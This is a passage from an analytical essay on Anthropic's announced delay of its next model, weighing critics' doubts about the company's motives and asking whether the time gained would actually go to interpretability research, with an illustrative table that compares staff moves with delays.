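Some critics distrust the proposal because of who made it. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale. Scientific American reported that sceptics could also read Anthropic's earlier warnings about self-improving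 AI as a business strategy.

Anthropic's share price also rose when it announced the delay, by about 8% in early trading according to Parekh. This suggests that the delay cost shareholders less than one might expect, which makes it weaker evidence of sacrifice. The rise doesn't show that the company delayed training to please investors.

A self-interested company's arguments about risk can still be right. Its motive matters more when the public has to take its word for something, such as whether it is really holding back or what it is doing with the time. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf's most useful point is his reply that those supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. The November principles partly meet this objection, since they would let the government block a model, but Anthropic's current steps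 are voluntary, so it can drop them at any time.

### Where the extra time would go

Even if all these objections failed, more time for risk prevention would not necessarily mean more understanding. Anthropic says it will use its delay to protect the weights of its next model and improve the model's alignment. Engineers can protect weights without knowing what they do, and can improve a misuse classifier by giving it better examples. Alignment research sometimes depends on interpretability, but much of it consists of changing how a model is trained and testing the result.

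Spending on interpretability is also hard to trace. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in independent evaluation, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). The work includes testing models and their safeguards. Evaluators may well use interpretability tools, but the companies have not set the money aside for interpretability.

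Anthropic's figure of more than 100 people covers alignment, security and safeguards together, so it doesn't show how many will study the insides of models. To see why the number matters, suppose that a company has 1,000 technical staff and that 5% of them, or 50 people, work on interpretability. Both figures are guesses. In the four months between models, those 50 people do 200 person-months of work. The company could add to this in several ways:

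| Change | Extra interpretability work before the next model |
|---|---|
| Delay the next model by six weeks | About 70 person-months |
| Move 20 people to interpretability, with no delay | 80 person-months |
| Move 100 people to interpretability, with no delay | 400 person-months |
| Delay the next model by eight months | 400 person-months |

When few people work on interpretability, moving staff into it adds research much faster than waiting does. A company that moved 100 people would do as much extra work as one that delayed its next model by eight months and changed nothing else. If the real share is larger than 5%, delay compares better. The table also overstates the benefit of transfers, because people who have spent years on pretraining would need time to learn the new field, a hundred newcomers wouldn't be a hundred times as useful as one, and some work can't be sped up by adding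 people.

Existing interpretability researchers might not use the extra time to explain how models work. Anthropic's team has already turned towards nearer-term safety work, so a short delay would probably improve methods for detecting dangerous behaviour before it improved explanations.

Some signs point the other way. OpenAI has brought in Goodfire, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. If the report is accurate, OpenAI apparently sees a lot of value in interpretability, though possibly as much for building better models as for making them safe.

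Governments could try to direct the time gained by slowing down towards understanding, but none of Amodei's five principles clearly does so. The fifth would hold back a powerful model until safety and security improved to match. A company could meet that condition with stronger safeguards, without understanding the model any better. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap could free chips for interpretability, but a company could just as easily use them to serve more customers.

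A stricter law could require developers to explain certain behaviours of their current model before they train the next one. Regulators would need a way to tell a correct explanation from one that merely sounds good, and interpretability researchers still disagree about how to do that.
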